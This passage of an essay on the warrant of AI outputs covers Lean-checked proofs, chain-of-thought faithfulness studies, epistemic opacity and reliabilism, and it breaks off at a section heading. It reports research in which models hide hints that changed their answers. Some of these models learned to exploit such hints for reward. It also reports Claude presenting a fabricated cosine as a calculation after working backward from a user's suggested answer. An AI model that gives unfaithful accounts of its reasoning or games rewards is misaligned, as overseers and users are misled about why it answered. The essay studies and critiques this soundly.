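One answer is yes, because how someone finds a proof is separate from what supports the theorem afterwards. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called these the context of discovery and the context of justification. Arkoudas and Batzoglou note that before Andrew Wiles published his proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1995, mathematicians only suspected that the theorem was true. His proof justified believing it, and would have done so even if its main idea had come to him in a dream. Similarly, an accepted string proves the theorem however the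 program produced it.

The other answer is no, because the random generator doesn't respond to evidence. It would have produced the same string whether or not the string was a proof. If the program had announced the theorem without running Lean, it would have been right by luck, like the person who guesses when a bridge opened.

The second answer is correct about the generator, but the announcement came from the generator and the checker together. The program announces a theorem only after Lean has accepted a proof, and Lean would have rejected an invalid one, so the announcement does respond to evidence. It is warranted if the formal statement is right. On Sosa's account, the success is due to the checker's competence, not the generator's. This matters for judging whether the generator is good at mathematics, but not for judging whether the theorem is true.

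The same distinction applies when a model recalls a proof. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and another AI system, Aristotle, formalized them in Lean. Some of the problems already had published solutions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* points out that one of them, number 397, had been a question in China's selection test for the 2012 IMO. If the model remembered a solution, the Lean proof would support the theorem just as well, but it would be much weaker evidence that the model can solve open problems.

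A long proof almost certainly didn't come from blind search. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10³⁴⁰ strings of length 200, far too many to try. Real proof-finding systems get guidance. *Goedel-Architect* (2026) describes one that drafts a plan of the proof, then fills it in and revises it. The system solved three of the six problems from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, in each case starting from an ordinary written proof by Gemini 3.1 Pro. So a long proof that Lean accepts is usually evidence that whatever found it had some competence or had access to someone else's solution.

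Blind search also makes it more important to check the formal statement. If a mistake makes the statement easy to prove, a program that tries short strings first will probably find the easy proof and stop. For example, if the statement is that some number x satisfies 1/x = 0, and the proof system defines 1/0 as 0, the program would soon try x = 0 and report a proof. A mathematician who got that result would suspect a mistake in the statement.

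## Whether the stated reasoning produced the answer

A reader can check every step of a written solution and still not know whether the model used those steps to reach its answer. Reasoning is faithful if it describes the process that produced the answer. Soundness is separate because it depends only on the steps themselves. In each of the four cases below, a model gives the correct number of regions, 16, for the circle with five points.

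| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | The model counts lines and crossings, gets 16, and reports that calculation. | The model has memorized 16 and would have given it anyway, but it writes out the same calculation. |
| Unsound | The model sees 1, 2, 4 and 8, assumes that the number keeps doubling, and reports this. | A user suggested 16. The model adopts it, but gives the doubling pattern as its reason. |

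A model that works out an answer and one that recalls it from memory can write the same sound solution word for word, so even an expert who checks each step can't tell which solution is faithful. Good reasons support the memorized answer, but the model didn't rely on them, just as a prejudiced juror can vote for the verdict the evidence supports without relying on the evidence. To detect this, testers have to change something and see how the model responds, or examine its internal computation.

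### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced a test that adds a biasing feature to the prompt and checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. For example, they suggested an answer or arranged the sample questions so that the correct options formed a pattern. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that these features systematically changed the models' answers, but the models' reasoning didn't mention them.

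In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason at length before answering. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models probably didn't omit it for lack of space. Models that learned to exploit such hints for reward during reinforcement learning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

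Young used the same six categories of hint on 12 open-weight models and 498 questions:

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers again with a hint that favors a particular wrong option.
3. If it switches to that option, the hint counts as having influenced it.
4. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judges whether the reasoning acknowledges that the answer depended on the hint.

The models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times in response to the five kinds of hint below, and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

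| What the hint claims about the wrong option | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% |
| A tag in the question's metadata gives it as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% |
| Someone found it by accessing the answer key without authorization | 79.4% |

(The sixth kind moved the wrong option to the top of the list. It changed only 186 answers, and Young left it out of these rates.)

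All of these hints pointed to wrong options, so the rates may not apply to correct answers. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If other models behave similarly, they will most often leave out a hint when it has led them to the right answer, and that is when readers have the least reason to look for one.

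A user may also see only the final answer and not the reasoning before it. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompt told the models to select exactly one option, and a final answer that is little more than a letter leaves no room to acknowledge the hint.

### Unfaithful or incomplete

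An explanation can be accurate but incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly classify incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over many parts of the network, so any short verbal explanation omits some of it.

In tests of three small models, at least 80% of the answers that followed a hint came with reasoning that didn't mention it. Sampling 128 responses to each question gave an estimate of the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and a hint from a Stanford professor, the chance reached almost 90% at k = 16. For the other two models, it stayed below 50%. It hardly rose for hints in metadata or hints that marked an option with black squares.

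This suggests that Gemma can mention the professor, but a user normally reads one response. If the other 15 leave him out, most users will still get the wrong idea of why the model chose its answer. The kind of omission also matters. A doctor who lists three symptoms and forgets a fourth has given an incomplete explanation. If she wouldn't have made the diagnosis without a colleague's suggestion and doesn't mention it, she has left out what made the difference. Hint tests count only answers that changed when the hint was added, so an omitted hint is usually what made the difference.

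Zaman and Srivastava also measured whether the hint affects the answer through the reasoning text. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer given question x and reasoning c, and let x′ and c′ be the question with the hint and the reasoning the model wrote for it. Averaged over questions, the effects are

direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% with the original question and reasoning. Adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises this to 40%, a direct effect of 30 points. Keeping the original question but using the reasoning generated with the hint raises it from 10% to 50%, an indirect effect of 40 points. In the actual experiment, the indirect effect of the professor hint was clearly different from zero for every small model on every task, even though the reasoning never mentioned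 the hint.

So these texts influenced the answers, but they could still have been misleading. A hint may cause a model to write a one-sided argument for the hinted option, and that argument may then make the model more likely to choose it. The argument would have helped produce the answer without mentioning that the hint made it one-sided.

### Removing and changing steps

Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested the reasoning text more directly. They cut it short, inserted mistakes, paraphrased it or replaced it with filler, then checked whether the model's answer changed. The answer depended on the text much more for some tasks than for others.

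Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, applied a similar test to 16 models, including several that companies offer only through an online service. They deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time and asked for the answer again. A step is necessary if deleting it changes the answer, and sufficient if the model gives the same answer when it sees only that step and the question. Their score for a reasoning text is

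share of necessary steps × (1 − share of sufficient steps)

If two of six steps are necessary and one is sufficient, the score is 2/6 × 5/6 = 0.28. The table gives the share of necessary steps for four of the models when they judge whether a film review is positive and when they solve school mathematics problems.

| Model | Film reviews | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 4.8% |
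| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 91.3% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |

Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning "decorative" if it neither improves accuracy much nor contains many necessary steps, and "scaffolding" if it improves accuracy but few of its steps are necessary. They conclude that most leading models produce decorative reasoning, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks best predicts genuine reasoning.

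A low score shows that the model can recover the answer without the step, but not that the step played no part the first time. The model still sees the question and the rest of the reasoning, so it could work out the missing step again or copy the conclusion from a later one. In the medical example, the eleventh step names the diagnosis, so a model can copy it even when the third step is removed.

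Basu and Chakraborty consider whether a model might have several independent routes to its answer. They calculate that necessity of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 routes, which is implausible for a film review. But their formula gives 1,000 as the maximum, not the minimum. Two routes are enough to reduce necessity to zero, since deleting a step from one leaves the other intact.

The high scores for o4-mini have a different problem. The scoring program probably couldn't read many of the model's replies. Only 1.6% of o4-mini's steps on film reviews were sufficient, meaning that its answer from a single step almost never matched its original answer. Guessing at random between the two possible answers would match about half the time. If the program counted unreadable replies as changed answers, this would have lowered the share of sufficient steps and raised the share of necessary ones. A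 similar error had already occurred in the study. Correcting how the program read Claude's answers on a task about news topics reduced the share of necessary steps from 73% to 3.5%.

Without o4-mini, the claim about reinforcement learning rests mainly on the DeepSeek models. Basu and Chakraborty cite a study by Han and colleagues in which reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points. They propose rewarding a model during training when removing a step from its reasoning changes its answer. But that could teach a model to depend on fragile wording, and a good reasoner should often notice and restore a missing step.

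### Why the rates can't be compared

The results for DeepSeek-R1 show how much a figure depends on the test. The removal test used smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, so its figures are not for R1 itself.

| Test | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Answers changed by a hint whose reasoning acknowledges it | 39% |
| Young, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | The same, with more explicit hints | 74.8% |
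| Young, judged by text patterns and a panel of models | The same, with a looser criterion | 94.8% |
| Basu and Chakraborty, film reviews | Steps whose removal changes the answer | 36–40% |
| Basu and Chakraborty, mathematics | Steps whose removal changes the answer | 91–93% |

The difference between 39% and 74.8% doesn't show that DeepSeek-R1 became more faithful. Young suggests that the more explicit hints were easier to acknowledge, that the online service may have changed the model, and that his judge may have applied a broader standard.

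The choice of judge greatly changes the results, even on the same reasoning texts. For hints from a professor, Claude Sonnet 4 found an acknowledgment in 53.9% of cases. The other method, which accepted any text that matched a phrase such as "professor said", found one in 97.3%. Claude had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint. Suppose a model writes that the professor favors B, says it will check for itself, and then gives a weak argument for B. That text would pass the phrase match but might not meet Claude's criterion.

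The two methods rank the models differently in Young's results, although he says the ranking is stable. Qwen3.5-27B comes first by one method and seventh by the other, while OLMo-3.1-32B comes ninth and third. So even a claim that one model reasons more faithfully than another is incomplete without the method used to judge faithfulness.

Hint tests and removal tests also measure different things. When Zaman and Srivastava took reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced it with three dots, the answer often changed, in up to 60% of cases in one setting. In those cases, the reasoning affected the answer but left out the hint, which had also influenced it, so the two results are compatible.

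### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Tracing a model's internal computation can show how it reached an answer when there is no hint to plant and no reasoning text to cut. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59 in one word. Its developers traced which features contributed to this answer. A feature is a pattern in the model's internal numbers that responds to something recognizable, such as a number ending in 6. The developers found that the model used two parallel routes. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other worked out that the last digit was 5, since 6 + 9 ends in 5, and combining the two gave 95.

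When a user then asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is sound, but the trace showed Claude using a different one. The model learned to add because that helped it predict numbers, and it learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it. Nothing in this training required its explanation to match the way it adds.

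Tracing can suggest a route that the model doesn't use, so researchers also need to test the route by intervening. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 also appears when Claude predicts the year in a reference to volume 36 of a journal. Replacing it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model uses the feature to add.

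Other models seem to have their own ways of adding. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of helix. They propose that the models add by manipulating these helices, much as you can add hours by turning the hand of a clock.

Claude's answer of 95 can be well warranted despite the false explanation, because both routes depend on the numbers in the question. But the explanation may mislead a user about what else Claude can do. The school method it describes works for numbers of any length, while a rough estimate combined with a last digit might not.

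Claude explained the sum after giving the answer, so the explanation couldn't have produced the answer. In another case, the misleading text came first. Claude had to multiply cos(23423) by 5, and the user said he had worked the problem out and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, although it is about 0.755. Its text presented 0.8 as the result of calculating the cosine, but the trace shows that Claude had divided the user's answer by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for the division moved its response away from 0.8, and when the user suggested a different answer, Claude's reasoning ended at that number. On an easier problem involving the square root of 0.64, the trace showed a real calculation, and Claude got the right answer whatever the user suggested.

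These traces cover only part of the computation, so they can't rule out a calculation that the method misses. They also don't explain why Claude used the suggested answer. The researchers knew what to look for, but someone auditing an ordinary answer usually doesn't.

### Detecting unfaithful reasoning automatically

In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) try to make such examinations routine. They use a "Jacobian lens", which estimates the words that an internal state makes the model more likely to produce later. The lens translates the states in every layer into the same vocabulary, so researchers can follow how the states change as the model writes.

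The researchers compare pairs of reasoning texts about the same question, one labeled faithful and the other unfaithful. They divide each text into stages and calculate the average difference between the model's internal states for the two texts at each stage and layer. The lens identifies words associated with that difference. In the faithful texts, words about the question's context persisted, and words about checking became more prominent toward the end. In the unfaithful texts, the context words faded early and words about explaining and reporting dominated. A simple classifier uses these patterns to classify new texts as faithful or unfaithful.

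The classifier's average balanced accuracy, the mean of its success rates on faithful and unfaithful texts, was 0.749 for Qwen3 and 0.737 for Llama 3.1. Guessing would score 0.5, and the strongest earlier methods scored 0.655 and 0.644. This is an improvement, but it is not enough to establish that a single flagged text is unfaithful. Suppose 20 of 100 texts are unfaithful and the classifier is right about 75% of each kind. It will flag 15 unfaithful texts and 20 faithful ones, so most of the texts it flags will be faithful.

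The classifier also depends on its labels, so reading internal states doesn't settle what should count as a faithful report. If the people or models that assigned the labels marked reasoning as unfaithful whenever it didn't mention a hint, the classifier will learn to detect unmentioned hints, even in reasoning that Zaman and Srivastava would call merely incomplete.

### People misreport their reasons too

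One might object that this holds models to a standard that people don't meet. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether position had mattered, nearly all denied it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behavior by applying general ideas about what causes such behavior, rather than by observing what caused it. Claude's account of its addition looks similar, since Claude described how people usually add.

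The comparison is fair, and it is a good reason not to infer that a model is deceptive just because its explanation is false. But the explanation is still false. If a shopper's explanation is unreliable, we should judge her taste in stockings by her choices between pairs that actually differ. The same goes for models, which are easier to test because researchers can run the same model on the same question with and without a hint, while a shopper can't choose again as if for the first time.

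A stronger objection is that an argument can be good even if it didn't produce the answer, just as a proof supports its theorem however someone found it. If a model has memorized that the circle has 16 regions and then writes out a count of lines and crossings, the count is still correct.

A reader who follows the argument and sees that it works has a good reason to believe the answer, however the model reached it, and no longer needs to trust the model on this point. The argument gives much less support to a reader who can't follow it, because the same model might write an equally impressive argument for a false answer.

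The output's own warrant still depends on what produced it. If the model adopted 16 because a user suggested it, its answer is only as reliable as the suggestion. The sound argument attached to it is no evidence that the model will be right next time, since the next user may suggest 15.

The argument does show that the model can write out the count when it already has the answer. To test whether it can use the count to get an answer, one could ask it about 23 points without suggesting a number. The correct answer is 9,109 regions, which the model is much less likely to have memorized.

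## Whether warrant requires an explanation

A model can give a false explanation of how it reached a true answer, so it matters whether people need an explanation before they accept the answer. Suppose a doctor uses a diagnostic model that is nearly always right, although nobody can explain how it works. Whether she is justified in believing its diagnoses is a separate question from whether the diagnoses themselves are warranted.

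### Norman and Mr Truetemp

Internalists require a justification to be accessible to the believer, whereas externalists hold that facts she knows nothing about can justify her belief. Process reliabilism is an externalist theory, because a process can be reliable even if the believer has never thought about it.

Two well-known cases are meant to show that reliability isn't enough. In the first, which Laurence BonJour published in 1980, Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant on certain subjects, but he has no evidence that clairvoyance exists or that he has it. His clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour argued that Norman still isn't justified, because from his own point of view he has no reason to think the belief is true.

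In a 1990 thought experiment by Keith Lehrer, a surgeon secretly implants a device in Mr Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and gives him accurate beliefs about it. Mr Truetemp is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he never checks a thermometer. He believes, correctly, that it is 104 degrees Fahrenheit. Lehrer concluded that Mr Truetemp doesn't know this, since he has no idea whether his thoughts about the temperature are accurate.

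Suppose someone types a question into an unfamiliar website and believes the answer, and the system happens to be excellent. If Norman isn't justified, neither is this user. Mr Truetemp's case suggests that careful engineering alone doesn't change this. The developers' tests may justify the developers in trusting the system, but they don't justify a user who has never heard of them in doing so.

Alvin Goldman replied that Norman ought to be suspicious of his hunch. If he had such a power, he would probably have noticed other hunches coming true, and he hasn't. A reliabilist who takes into account what a sensible person would conclude in Norman's situation can therefore agree that he isn't justified.

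Neither case shows that a believer has to know how the process works, though. Suppose Norman writes down his next 200 hunches about the President, checks them against the newspapers and finds that all were right. He still doesn't know where the hunches come from, but he now has a good reason to believe the next one. Mr Truetemp could do the same with a thermometer, and the doctor with the records of past patients.

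### The argument from opacity

Many people nevertheless think that an unexplained output is one that nobody should believe. Their reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. A person is justified in accepting an output only if she has a reason to think that the process behind it is reliable.
2. Only knowledge of the steps of that process can give her such a reason.
3. Nobody can survey the steps by which a large AI system reaches an output.
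4. So nobody is justified in accepting the outputs of large AI systems.

The third premise relies on epistemic opacity, a notion that the philosopher Paul Humphreys developed for computer simulations. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) quotes his definitions. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. It is essentially opaque to her if, given her nature, she couldn't know them all.

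Juan Durán and Nico Formanek treat the relevant elements as the steps of a justification, like the lines of a proof. Someone may fail to know these steps because she has no access to them, perhaps when the computer discards them too quickly, or because she has them all but not enough time to check them. Durán and Formanek read "couldn't" in a practical sense. Checking every step of a simulation is logically possible, but human beings have limited time and memory.

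Language models are opaque by this standard even when nothing about them is secret. Anyone can download the weights of Llama 3.1 8B. But the model uses about eight billion of them for each token it writes, and someone who checked one multiplication a second, day and night, would need about 250 years to check the computation for a single token.

How opaque a process is also depends on which steps count as relevant. A programmer who knows what each of a computer's circuits does can follow a very short program without tracing every change of voltage. Describing a language model's calculation in larger units would similarly leave fewer steps to check, but so far researchers can do this only for fragments, as Anthropic's researchers did for part of the way Claude adds 36 and 59.

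The third premise therefore seems true for now, but the argument proves too much. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) repeats Richard Feldman's example of a novice and an expert birdwatcher who both believe that a bird is a pink-spotted flycatcher. Both are right, but the novice is guessing. The expert can't describe the brain processes that led her to recognize the bird, and might say only that she knows her birds. If justification required surveying those processes, she would be no more justified than the novice.

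A strict externalist can avoid the conclusion by denying the first premise, since on that view the expert's belief only needs to come from a reliable process. But the externalist must then explain what is wrong with Norman's belief. Denying the second premise is easier, because Norman's notebook gives him a reason to trust his hunches without revealing anything about how they arise.

### Computational reliabilism

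Durán and Formanek take the second route. Their theory, computational reliabilism, applies Goldman's process reliabilism to computer simulations but adds a requirement. A researcher who relies on a method of checking a simulation must be able to give reasons for thinking that the method is reliable. For example, if a simulation of how neighborhoods become segregated starts from random arrangements of people and its random-number generator is faulty, nobody should trust the results, however well the rest of the program works.

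This produces a chain of reasons, and Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where it ends. In practice, researchers stop at methods that nobody has a particular reason to doubt.

They name four sources of reliability:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the mathematical model, and validation compares the results with measurements of the world.
- Robustness analysis. Researchers build several different models of the same thing and see whether they agree. One team compared two simulations of an epidemic, one of which represented individual people while the other represented populations linked by travel.
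- A history of successes and failures with similar methods.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic.

A researcher can use all four without following the individual steps of a run, but they don't all carry over to language models. A simulation program is supposed to solve certain equations, whereas no equations give the opening dates of bridges. Verification can therefore establish that the software runs the network as designed, but not that the network's answers are right. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence when they learned from the same texts. Warrant for a language model's output therefore has to come mostly from validation, past experience and experts.

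*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and groups the signs of reliability into three types. The first is technical performance, including accuracy, error handling and data quality. The second is how well the system incorporates scientific knowledge, and the third is how it fares when the relevant community debates, tests and tries to replicate its results.

Durán's main example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data. In 2020, researchers used it to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Its search method had a good record, a sign of the first type, and it drew on established relations between diseases, genes and drugs, a sign of the second. Other doctors objected that the drug might weaken patients' defenses against other viruses. The original team largely accepted this concern for certain patients,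 and further laboratory tests supported the drug. On Durán's account, this exchange gave people more reason to rely on the system because it helped establish when the system's suggestion applied.

The third type can also count against an accurate system. Durán describes a network that predicted which pneumonia patients were at high risk, and rated those with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically right given the care those patients had received. But doctors expect such a prediction to be based on the same care for everyone, and a doctor who read the rating that way might wrongly send an asthmatic patient home.

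Durán calls transparency an internalist approach and his own an externalist one, by which he means internal and external to the algorithm. Traditionally, though, the terms concern whether what justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer. A published test report is external to the algorithm, yet a doctor who has read it can cite it as her reason. Internalists can therefore accept much of computational reliabilism, as long as the user or someone she has reason to trust knows about the signs of reliability.

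### The network that labelled faces "criminal"

Durán uses a notorious example to contrast the two approaches. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort more than 1,850 ID photos into "criminal" and "non-criminal". About 1,120 of the photos showed people with no convictions, and the rest showed people who had convictions or were wanted by the police. The network's AUROC was 0.954. Durán treats this as the share of correct classifications (about 95%), which an AUROC doesn't measure. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had probably found a real difference between the two sets of photos.

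According to Durán, transparency would justify the belief that a particular man is a criminal, whereas computational reliabilism would reject that belief. Under his definition of transparency, a belief is justified if someone shows how the algorithm reached its output and the believer has reason to accept that account. An explanation that traced the label "criminal" to the distance between the man's eyes and the curve of his mouth would meet this definition.

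But Durán ends his discussion of the case by saying that transparency is not much help, since the functions that produced an output can't also justify it. This contradicts his earlier claim, and it is the more plausible of the two. Knowing that the curve of a man's mouth produced the label gives no reason to think that he committed a crime. A defender of transparency would surely add that the steps leading to an output have to be good ones, and by that standard the label is unwarranted too. An explanation might even expose the problem faster than further testing, by showing that the network was sorting smiling faces from unsmiling ones.

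Durán's own reason for rejecting the label is that the network has no connection to what people know about crime. Whether someone counts as a criminal depends on laws, courts and social conditions, which the network doesn't take into account. Durán argues that this matters to a reliabilist even if the labels have usually been right, because a reliable method must tend to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, and a method with no scientific support may well fail on new ones.

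The composition of the sample already gives a reason to expect the network to fail. About 40% of the photos were of wanted or convicted people. Suppose the network classified 95% of each group correctly, and someone used it in a town where 1% of residents had a conviction. Of 10,000 residents, it would correctly label 95 as criminals and wrongly label 495 others, so about five out of six of its criminal labels would be wrong.

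### Instruments and experts

Eamon Duede, a more cautious critic of track records, thinks scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but that a good test score isn't enough to justify it (*Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, 2022). Two networks with the same test score can behave very differently in use. In many fields, unusual cases are collectively common, so a test set contains only a small part of what can happen. Because the networks are opaque, nobody can inspect them to see which one has learned something that will generalize.

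People do rely on other things that they can't inspect, so Duede asks whether the same grounds might apply to a neural network. He considers three:

- A physical process. Seventeenth-century astronomers didn't know how their lenses magnified things, but they were justified in trusting their telescopes, because a regular physical process connected the image with the object.
- A known procedure. Scientists can trust a simulation whose steps they can't check one by one, because they know the mathematical principles it uses and when those principles apply.
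- An expert's reasons. A physicist can accept a theorem from a mathematician without following the proof, because there is a proof that other mathematicians can check.

Duede argues that none of these fits. A network's output comes from a mathematical function, not a physical process that connects the output to its subject. The developers know how to run that function, but not what general rules it has learned. Even if the network has reasons for its output, nobody can evaluate them. Common explanation methods only estimate how the output would change if the input changed, and people then have to guess what the network was responding to. He concludes that deep learning needs a new kind of justification, perhaps from experiments on the networks.

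His comparison with telescopes helps show why a track record can be worth more for one device than for another. Someone who has tested a mercury thermometer at 10 and 20 degrees can trust it at 15, because mercury expands smoothly, but testing a chatbot on two bridges doesn't justify nearly as much confidence about a third. Magnus made a similar point about topics. The difference supports a weaker premise than the one in the argument from opacity, namely that a person who doesn't know how a system works needs more evidence about where it fails. She can get that evidence by testing the system under the conditions in which she plans to use it.

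The comparison with experts is less convincing for chatbots. Duede wrote about networks that classify and predict, which usually give no reasons. A chatbot can print a proof, which a mathematician can check without knowing anything about the network. If the chatbot prints only a date, there is no reasoning to check, and Duede's worry applies.

### What reliability doesn't justify

Smart and colleagues accept that reliability can justify believing a model's outputs without an explanation, but they deny that it can justify every use of them. Their example is COMPAS, an algorithm that officials use to help decide whether to release prisoners. It scores how likely a prisoner is to commit another crime.

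Suppose the scores are accurate, meaning that 60% of the prisoners with a certain score are arrested again. A prisoner with that score may have recovered from the addiction that led to his earlier crimes, which the algorithm didn't take into account. He has no way to present this to the algorithm, and the score provides no reason specific to him because it rests on statistics about other people. Smart and colleagues argue that a morally justified decision has to be open to challenge, and that someone has to answer for it. They recommend surrounding such models with carefully designed human procedures, which they call a moral "wrapper".

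This seems right, but it doesn't show that the officials' belief about the risk lacks warrant. They could be justified in believing that 60% of such prisoners reoffend and still be wrong to keep this one in prison without a hearing. The two questions overlap, since a hearing may reveal a mistake in his record or facts that make the statistic a poor guide to his case. If it does, the score alone no longer justifies the same belief about him.

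Explaining the algorithm would not be enough either. A court could replace it with a simple sum, such as two points for each earlier conviction and three for being under 25. Prisoners could all follow the calculation, but if nobody had the authority to change the result, they would be no better able to challenge it. They need a person who will listen to their objections and can act on them.

### Testimony or an instrument reading

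People usually believe a friend because they think he is telling the truth, and a thermometer because they think it responds to the temperature. A chatbot resembles both. It answers in sentences, as a friend does, but many philosophers think that testimony requires intentions or responsibility for what one says, and that machines have neither.

*Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka 2024) discusses Ori Freiman's proposal to settle this with a third category, "technology-based beliefs". Freiman doubts that theories of instruments can deal with outputs in natural language, because those theories were made for devices such as clocks and fuel gauges. He also thinks chatbots lack what testimony requires. Iizuka objects that the category is still only a sketch, since nobody has worked out when such beliefs are justified.

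Iizuka looks at the user instead. A user who believes a claim that a chatbot outputs is treating the chatbot as a testifier, while a user who infers something else from the output is treating it as an instrument. He compares the second case to reading a clock that he keeps ten minutes fast. When it reads 1:55, he believes it is about 1:45. Taken literally, the clock is always wrong, but it is useful because it is always wrong by the same amount.

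He has used ChatGPT in this way for translation. It often translated the philosophical term "defeat" into Japanese with a word for losing a battle or a game. Once he knew this, he could correct the translation by replacing the word himself. Users can learn a chatbot's recurring errors more easily than a person's, because they can ask it the same thing many times without being rude and millions of people can share what they notice.

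The two attitudes call for different checks:

| | Taking the output at face value | Interpreting the output |
|---|---|---|
| What the user believes | The claim in the output | Something she works out from it |
| What the chatbot has to be like | Right often enough on such questions, allowing for the errors she can catch | Stable, so that its outputs vary with the facts in a regular way |
| What she needs to check | Its success rate on similar questions and her own ability to spot errors | The pattern of its errors and her method of correcting them |

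Iizuka uses a simple model to show how much it helps to spot errors. Suppose a fraction a of a chatbot's claims are true, and the user correctly sorts a fraction b of both the true and the false ones, believing those she judges true and ignoring the rest. Then the share of true claims among those she believes is

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

If the chatbot is right 60% of the time and she sorts 90% of its claims correctly, the share of the claims she accepts that are true is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04), or about 93%.

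The result depends heavily on the assumption that she is as good at rejecting false claims as at accepting true ones. Suppose she accepts 90% of the true claims but also 60% of the false ones, because they sound just as plausible. Then only 69% of the claims she accepts are true (0.54 / 0.78). This may be closer to what usually happens, since Sadi and colleagues found that most of the wrong answers in their study contained no hedge. Iizuka acknowledges that nobody yet knows how well people can filter chatbot outputs.

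Whether or not a chatbot's outputs count as testimony, which is disputed, a user who takes them at face value needs evidence that the chatbot is reliable, as she would for an unfamiliar instrument. If a friend gives her the wrong date, she can blame him for carelessness, and his wish to avoid blame gives her some reason to trust him. She can't rely on that with a chatbot, even if it apologizes.

### Explaining the output and explaining the fact

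Scientists often explain a model after training it, for instance by highlighting the parts of an image that most affected the result. Cynthia Rudin and other critics object that such explanations only approximate what the model does. Some popular methods can do no better than guessing at a network's behavior.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Nick Oh, 2024) replies that these methods can still contribute to science, because understanding a model is different from understanding the phenomenon it is about. Its example is a study by Klein and colleagues, who trained models to recognize type 2 diabetes from images of pancreatic tissue. Researchers have usually focused on beta cells, which produce insulin, but the explanations indicated that the best model relied mainly on two other types of cell and on nerve tissue. They also drew attention to fat cells near the clusters of hormone-producing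 cells. Klein and colleagues then measured the distances and found that the clusters were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, after allowing for age, sex and body mass index.

Here a rough explanation was good enough, because it only had to suggest what to measure. The measurements justify believing that the distances differ, and would do so even if the explanation had misdescribed the model. They don't establish that fat cells help to cause the disease, which would take further experiments. Oh's defense covers only models that scientists train to predict something, and explicitly excludes generative models. A chatbot user who reads an explanation without testing what it suggests lacks the kind of evidence that the measurements provided here.

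"Explanation" can mean an account of how a result was produced or of why what it reports is true. Suppose a thermometer shows that a child has a temperature of 39°C. An explanation of how the thermometer works gives the parents some evidence that the reading is accurate. A second explanation, that the child has an ear infection, tells them why the temperature is high. The parents can be justified in believing the reading without either explanation if they know that the thermometer has been accurate before. A doctor who wants to treat the child needs the second explanation, which knowing how the thermometer works doesn't provide.

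The two kinds of explanation also have to meet different standards. A diagnostic model's account of how it reached its diagnosis is evidence of reliability only if the account is faithful. Its account of how the disease produces the patient's symptoms has to be true. A doctor can check that against the patient and the medical literature, even if the account had nothing to do with how the model arrived at the diagnosis.

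## Grading the answer and the process together

When a model is tested or trained, outcome grading scores only its final answer, while process grading scores the steps or the use of evidence behind the answer, either as well or instead. A model that answers 16 to the question about the circle with five points gets full marks from an outcome grader whether it counted the crossings or assumed that the number keeps doubling. A process grader should accept the counting and reject the assumption.

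### Two early experiments

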